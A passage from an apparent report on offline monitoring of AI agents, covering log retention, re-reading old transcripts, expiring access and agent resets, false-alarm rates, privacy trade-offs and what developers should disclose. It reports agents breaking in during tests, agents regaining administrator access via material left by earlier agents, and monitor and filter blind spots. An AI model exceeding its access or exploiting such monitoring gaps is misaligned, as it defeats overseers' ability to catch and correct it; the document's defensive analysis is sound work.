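Companies therefore need to look for gaps in their records as well as for harm. Mandiant advises organisations to test regularly whether their critical systems are producing the records defenders expect, and to set up alerts for when logs unexpectedly stop. An AI developer could also compare the amount of text its models produced each day with the amount in that day's monitored transcripts. Any large difference would mean that agents were working unmonitored.

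### Keeping records long enough

Logs that cover nearly all episodes may cover very few of the long ones. In the two-type example, logs that go back 60 days would include the start of more than 95% of all episodes, but only 14% of the quiet ones. To include the start of 95% of the quiet ones, a company would need logs going back

400 × ln 20 ≈ 1,200 days

which is more than three years. Mandiant considers the standard 90 days inadequate because the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393. It recommends sending logs to central, long-term storage immediately, so that an intruder who wipes a machine can't also wipe the evidence. An organisation that can't show what an intruder took may have to assume, and tell its customers, that the intruder took everything.

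Long retention may be the only reason anyone discovers an incident involving an AI agent. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the record of the January break-in months before anyone looked for it in August.

Companies should also keep the raw transcripts, not just the parts a monitor flagged. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap was on its feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the setting that turned off blocking of help with biological weapons also turned off logging of anything suspicious. As a result, there were conversations on record from that period but no flags.

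Storing text is much cheaper than having a model read it. Suppose agents complete 130,000 runs a day and each leaves a 5-megabyte transcript. A year of transcripts would take up about 240 terabytes and cost around $5,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Those transcripts would contain about 60 trillion tokens, so having a model read them all once, at $1 per million tokens, would cost about $60 million.

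### Reading old transcripts again

A newer model may detect harm that an older monitor missed. When Anthropic discovered the gap on its feedback platforms, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written in all 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

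People therefore had to read only 92 transcripts to check eleven months of conversations, because the search had one narrow target. A search for any kind of harm by an agent would flag far more. The Next Web also reports that the discovery led Anthropic to conclude that other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

A cheap first stage makes wider searches affordable. Anthropic's search for break-ins first checked transcripts for signs of internet access and passed only 2% of them to a model. At that rate, the $60 million re-reading would cost about $1.2 million plus the cost of the first stage. This saving depends on harm leaving a simple trace, such as an unexpected web address. A subtle error in a research result would not leave that trace, so finding it would need a different search.

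Companies should also re-read stored transcripts on a regular schedule. Anthropic began its July search because of another company's disclosure, and Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If a company searched every quarter with its latest monitor, anything the monitor could recognise would stay hidden for at most about three months. The company would also need a complete list of what it had stored, because without one it could overlook a batch of transcripts, as Anthropic did in July.

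### Limits on how long an episode can last

Some measures end an episode without anyone having to detect it. If a password or access token expires, whoever is misusing it has to obtain another. With a limit of L days on every episode, the mean length becomes

∫₀^L S(t) dt

In the two-type example, a 90-day limit cuts total active time by 54% without better monitoring, while the median duration stays at 7.5 days. Such limits affect almost only the longest episodes.

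Companies already use limits of this kind against human intruders. Anthropic requires people and programs with privileged access to its cloud systems to prove their identity again every hour. In 2026 it also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold customer data or model weights. Mandiant recommends that administrators' privileges expire after a set time.

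Mandatory leave is an older precedent from fraud control. Many banks require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off each year. Some frauds need daily attention, for example to move money between accounts before a customer notices it is missing. While the fraudster is away, the fraud may fail, or the colleague covering the job may see something odd.

The equivalent for an AI agent would be to end its session regularly and give the work to another agent. A fresh copy of the same model is a weak substitute for the bank's second employee, because it will tend to judge things the same way. A different model, or occasionally a person, would be better. The replacement should start from the original instructions and the actual files, as well as any summary the previous agent wrote.

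A reset achieves little if the next agent can pick up where the last one stopped. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access partly by using material that earlier agents had left behind. The developer would need to replace credentials and clear out old working files at each reset. Resets also interrupt legitimate long projects, so the right interval between resets depends on how much an agent loses by starting again.

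Time limits on access shorten active time but not detection lag. An agent that leaks a file in its first hour has done that harm whether its access lasts a day or a year. Credentials that renew automatically don't limit active time.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. In Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, six were harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

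true alarms = 6 × 0.9 ≈ 5

false alarms = 141,000 × 0.001 = 141

About one alarm in 27 is true. For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one harmless run in 26,000.

For an occasional search, 141 false alarms are manageable. At half an hour each, one person could check them in about two weeks, which is very little work for finding five break-ins. Continuous monitoring takes more work. At the same error rate, 130,000 runs a day would produce 130 false alarms, enough to occupy eight people full-time.

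Companies can reduce the work by filtering the alarms. In April, Anthropic's filter discarded 95% of what one of its monitors had flagged. In a test, it passed four of five planted attacks on to human reviewers. At those rates, seven of the 141 false alarms and about four true ones would remain. But with only five attacks in the test, the share of attacks that survive the filter could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

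The filter has also discarded real incidents. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through the pipeline, probably because the filter prioritized more catastrophic kinds of harm.

Reviewing a random sample of discarded alarms would be a good use of spare reviewing time. In the example, about one in 125 discarded alarms comes from a harmful run, compared with one in 23,500 runs overall, so reviewing a discarded alarm is nearly 200 times as likely to reveal harm as reviewing a run chosen at random. Reviewers still need some fully random audits, since only those can find harm the monitor never flagged.

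Reviewers can also dismiss true alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes rejected its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer. By August it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A reviewer who has seen 26 false alarms in a row may not look hard at the 27th. Mixing planted attacks into the queue would show how often reviewers dismiss real ones.

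### Where to use each kind of monitoring

The measures differ in whether they shorten the harmful activity itself or only the time until someone notices it.

| Measure | Active time | Detection lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | Can cut it to almost nothing | Short for whatever it recognises | Interrupts harmless work |
| Offline review | Shortens it only if the agent is still running | Hours or days | Misses whatever the monitor and filters miss |
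| Random audits | Shorten long episodes | Weeks or months | Can't find harm that reviewers don't recognise |
| Re-reading old transcripts | Rarely affects it | Months, but works on old cases | Needs complete records |
| Expiring access and resets | Limit it directly | No effect | Fail if agents can resume |

Real-time blocking should get most of the money if speed matters most, and it is clearly the right choice for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment or the publication of a malicious package. But a check that judges actions one at a time needs a far lower error rate than a check on whole runs. If it wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt 63% of 1,000-action runs. Developers can limit interruptions by blocking only at the few points where an agent could do something irreversible.

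If rare, long-undetected episodes cause most of the harm, money should go to wider coverage, varied detectors, audits and long retention. OpenAI's review within 30 minutes of the end of a session is already fast enough for harm that builds up over months. Cutting that to five minutes would achieve much less than monitoring activity the review doesn't cover.

If agents can't stay hidden for long, it is because developers keep records and read them, so retention and regular searches would still be worthwhile. Random audits would find little that other monitoring had missed. There is still a good argument for at least a small audit programme, because unnecessary audits would only waste some reviewers' time, while a developer that wrongly skipped them could face episodes lasting for years.

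Anthropic bases part of its confidence in offline monitoring on the idea that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once. If a model has n good opportunities and attacks independently at each, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which falls towards 37% as n grows. In the other cases the model either never attacks or gives the monitors at least two chances to catch it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but repeated attempts don't help if every one of them falls into the same blind spot. Anthropic itself claims significant protection only against harm from which it could recover.

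The three views disagree more about priorities than about methods, so a developer that doesn't know which is right can divide its budget among them. It can check irreversible actions in real time, use cheap offline monitors to read as much of the rest as possible, and have people split their time between alarms and random audits. If monitoring costs as much as Partnership on AI fears, a company may be tempted to cut the audits first because they rarely find anything.

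### Privacy

Long retention is hardest to justify for customers' data. An agent's transcript may contain medical records, legal advice or a company's plans, and a large store of transcripts is a target for thieves. Some customers pay to have the developer keep none of their data.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer that it kept none, because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. The company has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests over time. The commentary predicts that some heavily regulated organisations will leave because of this policy.

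Thirty days is a compromise that would still miss a lot, since 38% of intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data lasted longer. A developer could delete the content of customers' transcripts after 30 days but keep a less detailed record for longer, such as which tools an agent used and which addresses it contacted. That would be enough to find an unexpected break-in, though not a subtle flaw in an agent's work. Even this record can reveal a lot about a customer's business, so the customer should know it is being kept.

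Transcripts of the developer's own tests are easier to keep for several years. They usually contain little or no customer data, so keeping them would pose little privacy risk, and storage would be inexpensive. All of the long detection lags that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from such tests.

### What companies should report

Outsiders can't yet judge how well offline monitoring works. GovAI argues that the information published by Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies it knows to have published any, is insufficient. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts of the harmful things an agent might do. GovAI recommends that companies:

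- report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, for each type of use;
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks reach human review;
- report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate;
- report the time lag between an attack and its detection;
- make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real agent might carry out.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that the company acts on. If a company monitors 90% of activity, 72% of attacks in that activity reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company acts on only 58% of attacks. A company that published only how often its monitor raised a flag could make its monitoring look much more effective.

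One number isn't enough to describe the time lag. A company could report the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, which are the times within which it detects 50%, 90% and 99% of attacks. It should count the attacks it never detected. Suppose it plants 100 attacks and watches for 180 days. It finds 80 on day 1, ten on day 30 and two on day 60, and never finds the other eight. The 50th percentile is then one day, the 90th is 30 days, and the 99th is more than 180 days.

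| Percentile | Using only the 92 attacks it found | Using all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 day | 1 day |
| 90th | 30 days | 30 days |
| 99th | 60 days | More than 180 days |

Leaving out the eight missed attacks changes only the 99th percentile, which is the figure that matters most for long episodes. With those attacks included, that percentile can be accurately reported as "more than 180 days". An average of the 92 known lags would not show this.

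Real testing programmes plant attacks on different dates, so some will have been waiting for much less time than others when the company writes its report. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all detection days up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of attacks still undetected and under observation just before detection day i, and dᵢ is the number found that day. An attack the company planted last week counts for one week and then drops out of the calculation, instead of counting as a success or a failure.

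Measuring the 99th percentile also takes a lot of tests. A company needs about 300 planted attacks to have a 95% chance that at least one falls in the slowest 1%. No company has that many real incidents. But planted attacks measure the lag only for the kinds of attack someone thought to plant, so companies should publish the lags for real incidents separately.

For each real incident, companies could give the dates when the harmful activity began and ended, when someone first noticed it, and when the people able to stop it understood what it was. OpenAI's internal message boards show why the last two dates can be weeks apart. Companies should also say whether continuous monitoring or a special search found the incident.

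Publishing too much detail about monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. Anthropic leaves specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public reports, partly to keep them out of future training data. Percentiles avoid most of this problem because they show how slow detection can be without revealing where the gaps are. Outside reviewers could check the details in private. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for METR's future reviews, which could include the reviewers planting the attacks themselves.

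Anthropic has said it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Fixed criteria would especially help with reporting detection lags, because a company that can choose which incidents to describe may leave out the ones it took longest to find.
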